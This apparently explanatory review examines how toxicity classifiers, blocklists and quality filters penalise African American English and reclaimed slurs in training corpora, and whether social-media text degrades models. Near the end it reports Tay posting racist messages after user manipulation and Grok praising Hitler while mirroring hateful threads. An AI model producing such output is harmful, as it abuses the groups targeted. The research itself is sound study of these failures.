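They then trained a toxicity classifier on each set. The first classifier wrongly labelled 46.3% of the non-offensive AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0% of the white-aligned ones. The second wrongly labelled 26.0% and 4.5% as abusive. These rates do not transfer directly to web text, because the tweets came from keyword searches and raters had called more than three quarters of the first set offensive, so its classifier learned to predict that label often. The rates could also be too low, because they treat the raters' labels as correct.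 If raters and the classifier both called a harmless AAE tweet offensive, it did not count as an error.

Sap and colleagues also applied the first classifier to ordinary tweets. On average, it gave AAE tweets a 38.7% probability of being offensive and white-aligned tweets 18.5%. For tweets by survey participants who had stated their race, the figures were 20.0% for African Americans and 13.5% for white people. This gap was smaller, perhaps because African Americans often tweet in other varieties of English, but it did not depend on guessing anyone's dialect from their words. The comparison still assumes that the average tweet is no more toxic in one group than in the other.

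Sap and colleagues asked new raters to label 1,351 tweets to test whether context would change the labels. One group saw only the text, a second saw the text and the tweet's likely dialect, and a third saw the text and the author's likely race. The table gives the answers for AAE tweets.

| What raters saw | "Yes, it could offend someone" | "Yes, it offends me" |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
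| Text and likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Text and likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information made raters significantly less likely to think that a tweet could offend someone. Only information about race significantly changed whether they were offended themselves. But the second and third groups were also told that certain words, including the suffix "-ass", are harmless in AAE or when Black people use them, so the experiment tested the effect of this advice as well as of context. Some raters may also have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. The experiment still shows that an easy change to the instructions can alter the labels.

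The bias also appears in other datasets. Davidson and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each of five sets of labelled tweets and applied it to Black-aligned and white-aligned tweets. The table gives the most common abuse label in each set.

| Training tweets | Who labelled them | Label | Black-aligned | White-aligned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,849 | Researchers | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
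| 6,909 | Feminist and anti-racism activists | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| 24,783 | Crowdworkers | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| 20,360 | Researchers | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| 91,951 | Crowdworkers | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

The classifier trained on the activists' labels still flagged Black-aligned tweets as sexist about twice as often as white-aligned ones. Part of each gap comes from word choice. The form of the n-word that ends in "-a", which African Americans typically use innocuously, appeared in 2.25% of Black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones. When Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets that contained it, most gaps shrank and a few reversed. One classifier classified 57.8% of these Black-aligned tweets as hate speech, compared with 64.5% of the white-aligned ones.

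Nobody had checked which tweets in this comparison were abusive, so the ratios measure how often the classifiers flag each group's tweets, not how often they are wrong. Davidson and colleagues also acknowledge that the dialect classifier may recognise AAE partly by the same words that the toxicity datasets associate with abuse, which would exaggerate the gap.

### Who the raters are

Sap and colleagues studied raters again in 2021 and asked about their beliefs. In one study, 641 people rated the same 15 posts. In the other, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six raters per post.

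Raters' beliefs mattered most for posts that were hostile to Black people, such as "I don't get government benefits just for being white". In the first study, raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to find these posts less racist (a correlation of −0.57).

The pattern was much weaker for AAE posts. People with more racist beliefs found them slightly more racist, but the correlation was 0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation in ratings. Beliefs had no significant association with how offensive people found these posts. White and Black raters did not differ significantly either, though the researchers had expected them to. In the second study, whose AAE posts could also contain swearing or slurs, conservative raters rated the posts as more offensive and more racist.

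These results suggest that white raters misreading Black speech may not be the whole explanation, and that recruiting more Black raters might not be enough to correct the labels. They better support the broader claim about particular readers. For anti-Black posts, Perspective's scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with those of people who scored low. The difference fell just short of statistical significance, and Sap and colleagues call the comparison a pilot study.

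### Reclaimed slurs

Members of some communities use the slurs aimed at them as terms of pride or affection, so the same sentence can be friendly from one speaker and hateful from another. For *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024), Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues took 109 tweets by non-binary users and replaced the slur in each with others. Six transgender and non-binary annotators judged 15.5% of the resulting tweets harmful if the author belonged to the group the slur refers to, and 82.4% harmful if the author did not.

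Training data rarely comes with information about who wrote each text, but phrases such as "some of us" sometimes show that the author belongs to the group being discussed. Dorn and colleagues tested Perspective, Detoxify and three language models on posts with such clues. GPT-3.5 flagged 93% of the few harmful posts, but only 5% of the posts it flagged were harmful. Stating in the prompt that the author was a member of the group raised this to 7%, and adding worked examples raised it to 10%. Detoxify had already scored the original tweets as highly toxic, so the test concentrates on hard cases and overstates how often classifiers misjudge ordinary posts by queer users.

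Classifiers can learn that a rude word is harmless if their training data includes enough examples of harmless use. Sabadin and colleagues cite a test of four hate-speech detectors that handled harmless swearing almost perfectly but correctly classified only about 18% to 40% of reclaimed slurs. They attribute the difference to training data with plenty of friendly profanity and few slurs used in solidarity.

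Asking the community does not always give a clear answer. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, had Black, LGBTQIA+ and women annotators judge 100 posts for each of three slurs that target their own groups. Agreement was low, at 0.21 for the slur against women, 0.15 for the one against gay people and 0.06 for the n-word, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected at random and 1 is perfect agreement. There were few annotators, and they were recruited through networks of people who work in AI. Dorn's annotators had agreed much more often, but they worked from a written definition of harm, while Chance's had no training.

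### Newer classifiers and moderation models

Much of this evidence comes from Perspective and other classifiers built before 2020, but many later systems have the same problem. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services. The services wrongly flagged reclaimed slurs and replies opposing hate speech, and they missed hate expressed in coded language. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the others.

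Ghimire ran toxic-bert, an older open classifier that is still popular, on 10,000 tweets in AAE and 10,000 in standard English. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for the AAE tweets and 0.15 for the standard English ones. He assumed that every tweet was harmless, so some of the difference could reflect a real difference in toxicity.

Newer moderation models that follow a written policy may still misjudge context. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested four moderation systems, including Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, and four general models, including GPT-4o, on the same 300 posts as the study of annotators. None of the eight reliably matched the community's judgement, and the specialised moderation systems had no clear advantage over the general models. Adding explicit definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use changed the models' stated reasons more than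 their decisions.

All eight systems did worst on language that Black communities have reclaimed. But agreement among the annotators was also lowest for the n-word, at 0.06, so the systems had almost no shared judgement to match. Chance and Chang had to convert some systems' answers, for example by counting a post as derogatory whenever Llama Guard labelled it unsafe. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the results don't show how the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

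### What unequal error rates do to a corpus

An invented example shows how a modest difference in false positive rates affects training data. Of a million documents, 1% are in AAE, and 2% of the documents in each group are toxic. The filter catches 90% of toxic documents in both groups, but wrongly flags 10% of harmless AAE documents and 5% of other harmless ones.

| | AAE | Other |
|---|---|---|
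| Documents | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Toxic documents | 200 | 19,800 |
| Toxic documents removed | 180 | 17,820 |
| Harmless documents removed | 980 | 48,510 |
| Share of all documents removed | 11.6% | 6.7% |
| Harmless share of the removed documents | 84% | 73% |

Most of what the filter removes is harmless in both groups, because toxic text is rare. If t is the toxic share, c the share of toxic text caught and f the false positive rate, the harmless share of the removed documents is

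f(1 − t) / (f(1 − t) + ct).

If 20% of AAE documents were toxic instead of 2%, the share of removed AAE documents that are harmless would fall from 84% to 31% with the same filter. A classifier can therefore perform well on a test set with a lot of abuse and still remove mostly harmless text when it filters web data.

AAE's share of the finished corpus falls less than these percentages suggest, from 1% to about 0.95%, because the filter also removes other text. The worse classifier that Sap and colleagues trained in 2019 had false positive rates of 46.3% and 9.0%. At those rates, the filter would remove 47% of AAE documents, and AAE's share would fall to about 0.59%. Audits of training corpora and attempts to repair the classifiers help show which case is closer to practice.

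### Detoxified models and minority language

The same errors can also affect a model when it is corrected after training. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021), Xu, Pathak and colleagues applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2, all based on the same labelled comments. One trained the model further on non-toxic comments. Another, PPLM, used a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal state as it generated text. A third, GeDi, combined GPT-2's predictions with those of a smaller model. The last generated ten continuations and kept the least toxic.

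Xu and colleagues measured perplexity (lower is better) on harmless white-aligned tweets, AAE versions of the same tweets, and tweets that mention minorities. The detoxification method PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on the white-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on those that mention minorities. GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on AAE as on white-aligned English, and an extreme setting of GeDi, another detoxification method, raised that ratio to almost 400. The gap grew with the strength of every method that changed the model's predictions.

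Crowdworkers also compared the detoxified models' continuations of 50 AAE prompts and 50 white-aligned prompts with those of the original GPT-2. All four methods reduced toxicity, but writing quality fell more after AAE prompts, and the detoxified models tended to change the subject. One prompt described confronting a man who was disrespecting a woman. GeDi continued the AAE version with "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u".

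Xu and colleagues blame the labels that all four methods shared. Raters misjudge AAE as toxic, and comments that mention minorities are often attacks on them, so the methods steer models away from AAE and from mentioning minorities. The researchers argue that speakers of AAE may have to switch to standard English to get good results, and that a model which avoids naming a group adds to the stigma against it. Some of the damage probably came instead from training the methods on news-site comments and testing them on tweets.

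GPT-2 is far weaker than current models, which should not be expected to fail as severely. However, *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* still found a preference for standard English in six larger models. The study traces this preference most strongly to negative concord, as in "ain't nobody", which involves no rude words. Toxicity labels may therefore be only one cause of models' trouble with dialect, alongside the dominance of standard English in their training text.

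### Whether a filter can still do more good than harm

Defenders of filtering can accept all these errors and still argue that a filter prevents more harm than it causes. Toxic language mostly targets minorities, so the people whose dialect a filter penalises may also gain most from a model that does not insult them. In the invented example, the filter removes 18,000 of the 20,000 toxic documents and cuts the toxic share of the corpus from 2% to about 0.2%. It also removes harmless documents, including 980 in AAE.

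Wrongly removing a harmless post also does less damage in training data than on a social network. A moderator who deletes the post silences its author, but a post that a developer leaves out of a corpus stays online, and the model can learn the same words from other posts. Sabadin and colleagues, who are critics of these systems, warn that making a filter less sensitive to spare a dialect also reduces protection for its speakers.

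The researchers who object to filters have two good answers. First, AAE makes up so little of most corpora that the text left after filtering may not contain enough of it for a model to learn from, especially if the false positive rate is nearer 46% than 10%. Second, the removal figures overstate how much filters protect minorities, because filters catch slurs more easily than prejudice in polite language. A classifier can harm the same people both by removing "Wussup" between friends and by keeping the complaint about government benefits.

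Whether filtering does more good than harm depends on the error rates for the text that developers filter, and on how much the model loses with each document removed. None of these studies had speakers of AAE compare how well models trained on filtered and unfiltered text served them.

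## Can a filter tell harm from dialect and slang?

Most filters that researchers have tested on real training corpora treat text in African American English (AAE) worse than text in standard English, and one common word list removes AAE at nearly seven times the rate. It is less clear how much of this comes from mistaking dialect for harm. Much of the AAE on the web is song lyrics and social media, so a filter that penalises swearing, short posts or missing punctuation will remove a lot of AAE even if it doesn't penalise the grammar.

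### What the C4 blocklist removed

One of C4's filtering rules drops every document that contains a word from a public blocklist. The list was originally meant for a search engine's autocomplete suggestions, where suppressing a harmless word does little harm. To measure its effect on a training corpus, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared C4 with a version built without the blocklist in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*. They labelled each document with its most likely dialect, using a classifier that Blodgett and colleagues had trained on tweets.

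| Most likely dialect | Share of documents that the blocklist removed |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

The AAE figure is close to the worst case in the invented example above, where a filter with the error rates of a 2019 classifier removed 47% of AAE documents.

Most of what the list removed was not pornography. Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 removed documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary, and only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others covered medicine, science, law and politics. Among documents containing the identity terms they checked, those that mentioned sexual orientations were the most likely to be removed. But in a sample of 50 removed documents that mention "lesbian" or "gay", the researchers judged only 22% and 36% respectively to be inoffensive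 or non-sexual, so by their own assessment most of the sample was correctly removed. They still advise developers not to use blocklists on web text, because a word's meaning depends on who says it and where.

These figures cover the blocklist alone. C4's other rules had already cut the snapshot from 1.1 billion documents to 395 million. They discard lines without a closing punctuation mark, documents with fewer than five sentences, and documents to which a language detector assigns less than a 99% probability of being in English. A thread full of slang could easily fail all three rules, though none of them tests for harm. The dialect comparison includes only text that passed these rules, so it leaves out any AAE they removed.

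### How much AAE the corpora hold

*Data Caricatures* applied the same dialect classifier to 12 open corpora. For the largest ones, the researchers worked from samples.

| Corpus | Share of documents classed as AAE |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 (sample) | 0.18% |
| RefinedWeb | 0.12% |
| Dolma | 0.12% |
| C4 without the blocklist | 0.11% |
| The Pile | 0.08% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| OpenWebText | 0.03% |
| FineWeb (sample) | 0.03% |
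| DCLM-Baseline (sample) | 0.01% |
| RedPajama | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

The counts behind the two C4 rows give a second estimate of the blocklist's effect. Documents classed as AAE fell 37%, from 447,032 to 280,604, while the whole corpus shrank about 8%, from 395 million documents to 365 million, so AAE's share of the corpus fell by about a third. The gap between the two losses is slightly smaller than the one Dodge and colleagues found.

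The blocklist explains little of AAE's overall scarcity, since only about one document in 900 was classed as AAE even before it ran. Filters for educational value seem to have a much larger effect. AAE's share of FineWeb-Edu is about a thirtieth of its share of FineWeb, the corpus it was filtered from. Register explains part of this gap, because few people write teaching material in AAE and the filter removes casual conversation in any dialect. The researchers expected this and used FineWeb-Edu only as a baseline.

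### Whether these documents are really in AAE

Blodgett's classifier was trained on tweets, and it makes many mistakes on web pages. For *Data Caricatures*, three native speakers of AAE who had studied linguistics or computational linguistics rated about a thousand C4 texts that the classifier had labelled AAE. They recognised features of AAE in 45% of the texts with a classifier probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23% of those with a probability of 0.9 or more. Many of the texts were lists of search terms or artists' names, such as Lil Wayne. Weighting each probability band by its size gives about 42% for all documents with a probability of at least 0.5. Most of the documents in the count have a probability below 0.5, and the annotators rated none of those.

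This weakens any claim about the exact amount of AAE in a corpus, but the blocklist still probably removed more than 37% of the genuine AAE, because the annotators found AAE more often in the removed texts than in the kept ones. For instance, if half of the removed documents and 40% of the kept ones were really in AAE, the list would have removed 43% of it.

The blocklist also changed which features of the dialect a model would be trained on. A second program searched for 17 grammatical constructions, and all of them became rarer after filtering. Leaving out "is" or "are", as in "She working", was the most common construction before filtering and far less common afterwards. The researchers suggest the effect may differ by region and class, since speakers differ in how much they use each construction.

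Other findings complicate the case for keeping all this text. At least 12% of the C4 documents classed as AAE share a run of eight tokens with published hip hop lyrics, compared with nearly 15% before the blocklist was applied. Lyrics are part of Black culture, but people rarely talk to a chatbot in them, and the training text doesn't label them as lyrics. The annotators thought 51% of the C4 texts in which they found AAE were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Most of those looked machine-written, and the rest included posts by forum users imitating the dialect and advertisements by companies borrowing it ("Ball out by clicking the link below"). A model that learned AAE from such text would learn a caricature of it.

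The blocklist also removed some text that AAE speakers might be glad to lose. The three annotators, all native speakers, rated the removed texts as stereotyped, or as inappropriate for a model to write, more often than the kept ones. They still rated 28.9% of the kept texts as inappropriate and 24.5% as stereotyped, partly because the list misses respelled or starred-out words. But they agreed only slightly about what was inappropriate (0.19 on a scale where 0 is chance) and no more than chance about what was stereotyped (−0.02). Their ratings are therefore weak evidence that the list removes stereotypes.

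### How sixteen filters score AAE

*Data Caricatures* also tested 16 automated filters less crude than blocklists, including language detectors, a toxicity classifier and many quality filters. The researchers compared the scores of 235,490 AAE documents from the lightly filtered RedPajama-v2 dataset with those of an equal number in mainstream English. Thirteen of the 16 filters gave the AAE documents lower average scores and would therefore be more likely to remove them. Two of the three exceptions use Wikipedia as their model of good text, which is surprising because Wikipedia contains so little AAE.

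The comparison uses average scores, so it does not show how many documents a developer would lose at a given threshold. It also does not match the two groups by subject or genre. The AAE documents were shorter, averaging about 510 words or tokens against 785, and probably contained more lyrics and chat. Any of these differences could lead a filter to rate the mainstream documents more favourably.

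A second test compared three kinds of AAE. Eleven filters were more likely to keep transcripts of spoken interviews and conversations than lyrics or tweets, and 12 were more likely to keep tweets than lyrics. Filters can therefore score the same dialect quite differently depending on its source. They may keep the transcripts more often because these contain fewer of the words that lyrics and tweets are known for, but few such transcripts exist online. The researchers conclude that the choice of sources may matter more than the choice of filter.

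### Whose writing a quality filter rates as good

Quality filters score some styles and subjects higher than others, even within standard English. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter that OpenAI had described for GPT-3. This simple classifier is trained to distinguish Wikipedia, books and OpenWebText from a random sample of the web, and its score is the probability that a text belongs to the first group. They ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers, which they could match to census data on the surrounding area.

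Schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas got higher scores. With other factors held constant, a school in a wholly rural county would score about 7 percentage points below one in a wholly urban county. A doubling of local home values went with a score 1 point higher, as did a 17-point rise in the percentage of adults with a degree. Gururangan and colleagues call the individual effects relatively modest, and all the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

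Subject and style mattered more. Among opinion pieces, articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than articles about food, and doubling an article's length added 9 points. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points. This would put informal text such as forum threads at a disadvantage even without swearing, since people can hardly hold a conversation without those words.

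The scores also matched other measures of quality poorly. Articles from reliable and unreliable news sources scored the same. For essays from an English-language exam, the examiners' marks barely predicted the filter's score, while the essay question predicted it very well. Essays about whether advertisements exaggerate scored far higher than essays about travelling in a group, which tend to draw on personal experience. Pulitzer Prize-winning plays and poems scored lower than fan fiction. A filter like this measures how closely text resembles its reference set, so a developer who wants less toxic or more accurate text would have to select for that separately.

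GPT-3's filter is from 2020, and later filters use other reference sets. One popular filter takes part of its reference set from Reddit and raises the share of forum text. Developers can therefore change how much a filter favours formal writing by choosing a different reference set.

### Where readers disagree with filters

In their June 2026 audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues asked people whether they would have removed the text that filters flag. They collected sentences from Common Crawl that mention a gender or a region of origin, and tested four filters: a list of slurs, the C4 blocklist, the toxicity classifier used for the Dolma corpus, and HateBERT, a model trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. They also tested three guardrails, which are models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs: Llama Guard 3, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard.

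Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and decided whether each should stay in a training corpus. They would have kept 88.5% of those a filter had flagged and 91.3% of those a guardrail had flagged. One sentence that automated systems flagged but the students would have kept describes a drag queen and a young lesbian, whom it calls a "baby dyke", as a story's most compelling characters.

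The 88.5% is not a false positive rate for all web text, because Stranisci and colleagues deliberately chose more sentences on which the systems disagreed, which are presumably harder cases. They also asked the students to weigh the harm of keeping a sentence against the harm of removing it, rather than to judge whether it was toxic. For example, the students would have kept a claim that Democrats let in foreigners to win votes, as a political viewpoint, but a stricter reader might call it hostile. The students gave the same answer 85% of the time, and their agreement after correcting for chance was 0.46. Two people from one university course can't represent everyone a filter affects, and the researchers describe the exercise as a first-pass audit.

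The systems also flagged mentions of some groups more often than others. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, the C4 list matched 76.8% of those that mention transgender people and 48.5% of those that mention cisgender people. All three guardrails flagged the transgender mentions about 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as the cisgender ones. The slur list matched the transgender mentions less often, because it contains few words aimed at transgender people. Mentions of Central America had the most extreme rates, at 99.3% for the C4 list and 95.9% for Llama Guard. Many of these sentences may come from pornographic pages, since the C4 list is mostly sexual vocabulary and the slur list matched almost none of them. The audit has no human labels for each group to separate such cases from mistakes.

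The audit also measured what sentences say about people, not the dialect they are written in. It counts a standard English sentence about a transgender politician, but not a friendly AAE post that mentions no identity. It therefore supports the complaint that filters react to words regardless of how they are used, but it doesn't show how filters treat AAE.

### Attempts to repair the classifiers

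Raters' labels are one source of the bias, and several teams have tried to train fairer classifiers on those same labels. Zhou and colleagues began with a standard classifier trained on a widely used set of about 100,000 tweets, with the spam removed. This classifier wrongly flagged 16.8% of the non-toxic tweets in African American English (AAE).

Their first repair pairs the classifier with a helper model whose only input is how likely a tweet is to be in each dialect. During training, the helper accounts for whatever dialect alone can predict, so the main classifier is less likely to learn it. The developer then discards the helper. Another repair trains the classifier on only the hardest third of the tweets, on the theory that models learn shortcuts such as "swearing means toxic" from easy examples.

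The last approach corrects the labels. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-3 reword AAE tweets in mainstream English, so "Retweet if you fuck with this" became "Retweet if you like this". If a tweet was labelled toxic but a classifier rated the reworded version harmless, they changed the label to non-toxic. This changed 954 labels, or 12% of the AAE tweets marked as toxic. The table also shows how often each classifier flagged tweets by people who had stated their race.

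| Training method | Non-toxic AAE tweets flagged | Tweets by African Americans flagged | Tweets by white people flagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% | 1.74 |
| With a dialect helper | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% | 1.67 |
| Hardest third only | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% | 1.84 |
| Corrected labels | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% | 1.53 |

The dialect helper made almost no difference. Training on the hardest tweets reduced false positives on AAE but widened the relative gap between Black and white authors. Correcting the labels worked best on both measures, even though the method was rough and changed only one in eight of the suspect labels. When the researchers checked 50 of the changes, they agreed with 84%. The real improvement may be larger, because the test tweets kept their original labels, so a classifier was marked wrong whenever it disagreed with a biased rater. Zhou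 and colleagues warn against using GPT-3 this way in practice, because it had probably seen little AAE, and recommend recruiting AAE speakers to label the data.

Another fix is to use a separate toxicity classifier for AAE. Halevy, Harris and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework*, built a system of three models. A general classifier labels every tweet as toxic or not. If it labels a tweet toxic, a dialect classifier checks whether the tweet is probably in AAE, and if so, a second toxicity classifier makes the final decision. This second classifier was first trained on many unlabelled AAE tweets, so it should handle the dialect better.

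On the same set of tweets that Zhou and colleagues used, the false positive rate on AAE fell from 22.9% to 18.3%, with no loss of overall accuracy. On another set it fell from 30.8% to 26.2%. These rates were calculated from very few tweets, because the raters had labelled nearly all the AAE tweets toxic. That left about 17 non-toxic ones in the first test and 13 in the second, so each improvement amounts to less than one tweet, averaged over ten training runs.

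When Halevy and colleagues pooled several datasets and tested only for hate speech, their system cut false positives on African American English (AAE) from 3.5% to 0.8%, but the share of hateful AAE tweets it missed rose from 52% to 80%. Some of those tweets may have been mislabelled. When the researchers read the 17 AAE tweets that one version of their system had misclassified in a toxicity test, they attributed six of the errors to the raters. The specialised AAE classifier also still misclassified harmless uses of the n-word and "-ass", as ordinary classifiers do.

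A developer can test a filter for this problem by running it on AAE. *Data Caricatures* tested the toxicity classifier that Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) used for *Dolma*, their open corpus of three trillion tokens. That classifier, trained on Jigsaw's toxicity data, was one of the 13 filters that scored AAE less favourably.

### Language models as judges

A modern language model can use the context of a whole passage, so it ought to be better than a word list at telling a friendly insult from a real one. Developers already use such models to judge training text. Because running a large model on billions of pages is expensive, they often have it label a sample and then train a small classifier to copy its judgements. The developers of FineWeb-Edu did this with Llama 3, and their corpus has the lowest share of AAE in the table above. Several of the 16 filters in *Data Caricatures*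 use a language model to rate each text directly, and at most one of those can have been among the three exceptions.

Sabadin and colleagues tested this question more directly, with sentences that use the same rude word in different ways, such as "That's a great fucking idea" and a sentence that uses the word against women. They ran five open moderation systems, from a keyword list to two current guard models, in 11 languages and measured how reliably each ranked the harmful sentences above the harmless ones. The systems fell short of the study's standard, the accuracy of a single native speaker, in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language.

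The more capable systems did better in nine of the languages, which suggests that better models will solve part of the problem, but every system performed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written with Latin letters. Sabadin and colleagues also warn that an audit reporting only false positives can make a system look fairest in the language it handles worst, because a system that can barely process a language may also flag very little in it. The same could happen with a dialect. A developer could cut false positives on AAE to zero by never flagging it, and Halevy's hate-speech result is a partial example of this.

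None of this evidence separates the effect of AAE on a judge's scores from the effect of lyrics and chat. Separating them requires texts with the same meaning in both dialects. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) used such pairs to test reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during post-training so that it learns to write more of the kind that people prefer. Some of the AAE versions were machine translations, and people wrote the others. The reward models' agreement with human preferences was 4% lower on average for the AAE texts, and they frequently scored the mainstream version of a text above the AAE one. Because the paired texts differ mainly in dialect, this is better evidence of a bias against AAE itself than the comparison of 16 filters. However, the scores measure general preference, and a text can score lower for its writing quality without being rated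 as harmful.

Some of this preference may be correctable inside the model. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, activation steering outperformed both further training and prompting, with about twice the improvement of the best alternative, and the models kept most of their fluency in standard English. The experiment measured how models continue a text, so a developer who wanted to use a steered model as a filter would still have to test it on harmless and harmful AAE labelled by speakers of the dialect.

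## Does text from forums and social media make a model ruder or less able?

A filter that removes much harmless text may still be worth using if the text it targets does serious damage. In the best-controlled experiment on ability, a model got worse at reasoning and at handling long documents when researchers trained it further on only short, popular tweets. When such tweets made up a fifth of the extra training text, the loss was close to zero. There is less evidence on rudeness because most studies tested whether models answer correctly or refuse harmful requests, not how they talk to people.

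Ability can also change separately from tone and toxicity. A model can become worse at arithmetic while staying polite, and an informal answer to 7 + 5, such as "nah its 12 lol", can still be correct.

### How rough text reaches a reply

Insults and slang can influence a chatbot's replies even if they were never in its training data. A chatbot that answers posts on a social network reads the thread first and tends to match its tone. The developer can also specify a certain manner in the instructions the model reads before every conversation. When a chatbot posts something vile, the public sees only the output, so the post is weak evidence about training data until someone has ruled out the thread and the instructions as causes.

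Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot that imitated the casual speech of young Americans, on Twitter in March 2016. Within hours it was posting racist messages, and Microsoft soon suspended it and apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). A spokesperson blamed a coordinated effort by users to abuse Tay's "commenting skills", according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. Peter Lee of Microsoft Research then wrote that the attackers had exploited a vulnerability.

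*Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets by Tay* (The Hacker News, 2016) points out that Microsoft did not disclose the flaw in Tay. Some of the offensive tweets reportedly repeated users' words at their request, while others were Tay's own replies. The repeated messages are no evidence of what Tay had learned, since a program that only copied text would have posted them too. Microsoft had programmed Tay to learn from the people it talked to, so the language in its own replies may have come from them. It may also have come from text that Microsoft collected beforehand, and outsiders cannot tell which. Tay also predates today's large language models, so its failure is poor evidence of how they would respond to the same users.

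The more recent case is Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler and adopted the name "MechaHitler". When an account with a Jewish-sounding surname posted a provocation, Grok replied with "every damn time", a phrase from an antisemitic meme about such names (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*).

xAI blamed Grok's instructions. In its account, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports, a software update on the evening of 7 July accidentally brought back a set of outdated instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. Wccftech quotes the company's claim that this was "independent of the underlying language model". xAI tested the instructions and identified three lines as the cause, which Willison (2025) reproduces. They told Grok not to be afraid of offending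 people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. As a result, xAI concluded, Grok followed earlier posts in a thread even when they were hateful.

This explanation fits the sudden change and how language models work, since Grok already tended to match its context and now had an instruction to do so. Over the preceding holiday weekend, xAI had also told it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Users had noticed its political answers moving to the right, and in Fortune (2025) the programmer Lucas Hansen attributed that shift to changed instructions.

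But xAI had an obvious interest in an explanation that didn't blame its model, and experts told Czopek that the training material probably played a part. One of them, Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, noted that xAI had trained Grok partly on posts from X. He also thought a single sentence of instructions can fundamentally change a chatbot's replies, and both explanations can be true. None of the three lines mentions Jews or Hitler, so the meme must have come from the training text or the threads. The instructions explain why Grok repeated it that week. To measure the effect of training on X, someone would have to give the same instructions and threads to a similar model trained without those posts, and nobody seems to have published such a test.

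### The "brain rot" experiment

Experiments can isolate the effect of training text by giving otherwise identical models different text. *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (Xing, Hong and colleagues, 2025) is the most relevant one for social media. "Brain rot" is a popular term for the mental decline that people attribute to too much trivial online content. The researchers took four finished chat models, continued their pretraining on tweets from a public collection of a million posts, and then tested them. They defined junk tweets in two ways.

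| Definition | Junk tweets | Control tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Under 30 tokens long, with more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes in total | Over 100 tokens long, with none |
| Quality | GPT-4o-mini judged them to be junk, such as clickbait, conspiracy theories, spam or boasts about a perfect life | GPT-4o-mini judged them to be accurate, thoughtful or educational |

Three graduate students who applied the quality definition agreed with GPT-4o-mini 76% of the time. Each model trained on about 1.2 million tokens of tweets, the same amount for junk and control. It then trained on 5,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of instructions with answers, because continued pretraining damages a chat model's ability to follow instructions.

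Neither definition selects for rudeness. The classifier toxic-bert gave the engagement junk an average toxicity of 0.052 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.031 for its control. For the quality definition, the averages were 0.054 and 0.017. Popular short tweets were more negative in sentiment and slightly angrier than the long ones, but very few were abusive. The experiment therefore mainly tests triviality, and its results may not hold for hateful or friendly forums.

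### How much junk it took

Xing and colleagues tested the fullest range of junk proportions on Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model from Meta. The table shows its scores under the engagement definition. ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions, which the model answered after writing out its reasoning. RULER tests whether a model can find and combine information in a long text. AdvBench measures compliance with harmful requests, so a lower score is better.

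| Share of junk | ARC-Challenge | RULER | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| 0% | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 89.7 | 68.6 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 80.0 | 89.0 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 79.0 | 90.6 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

More junk generally meant worse reasoning and worse handling of long texts, which is good evidence that the junk caused the decline. But with 20% junk the model did about as well as with none. When junk was defined by quality, the model scored 77.6 on ARC-Challenge even with 80% junk, slightly above the 76.6 it scored with none. Only pure junk lowered the score, to 67.7.

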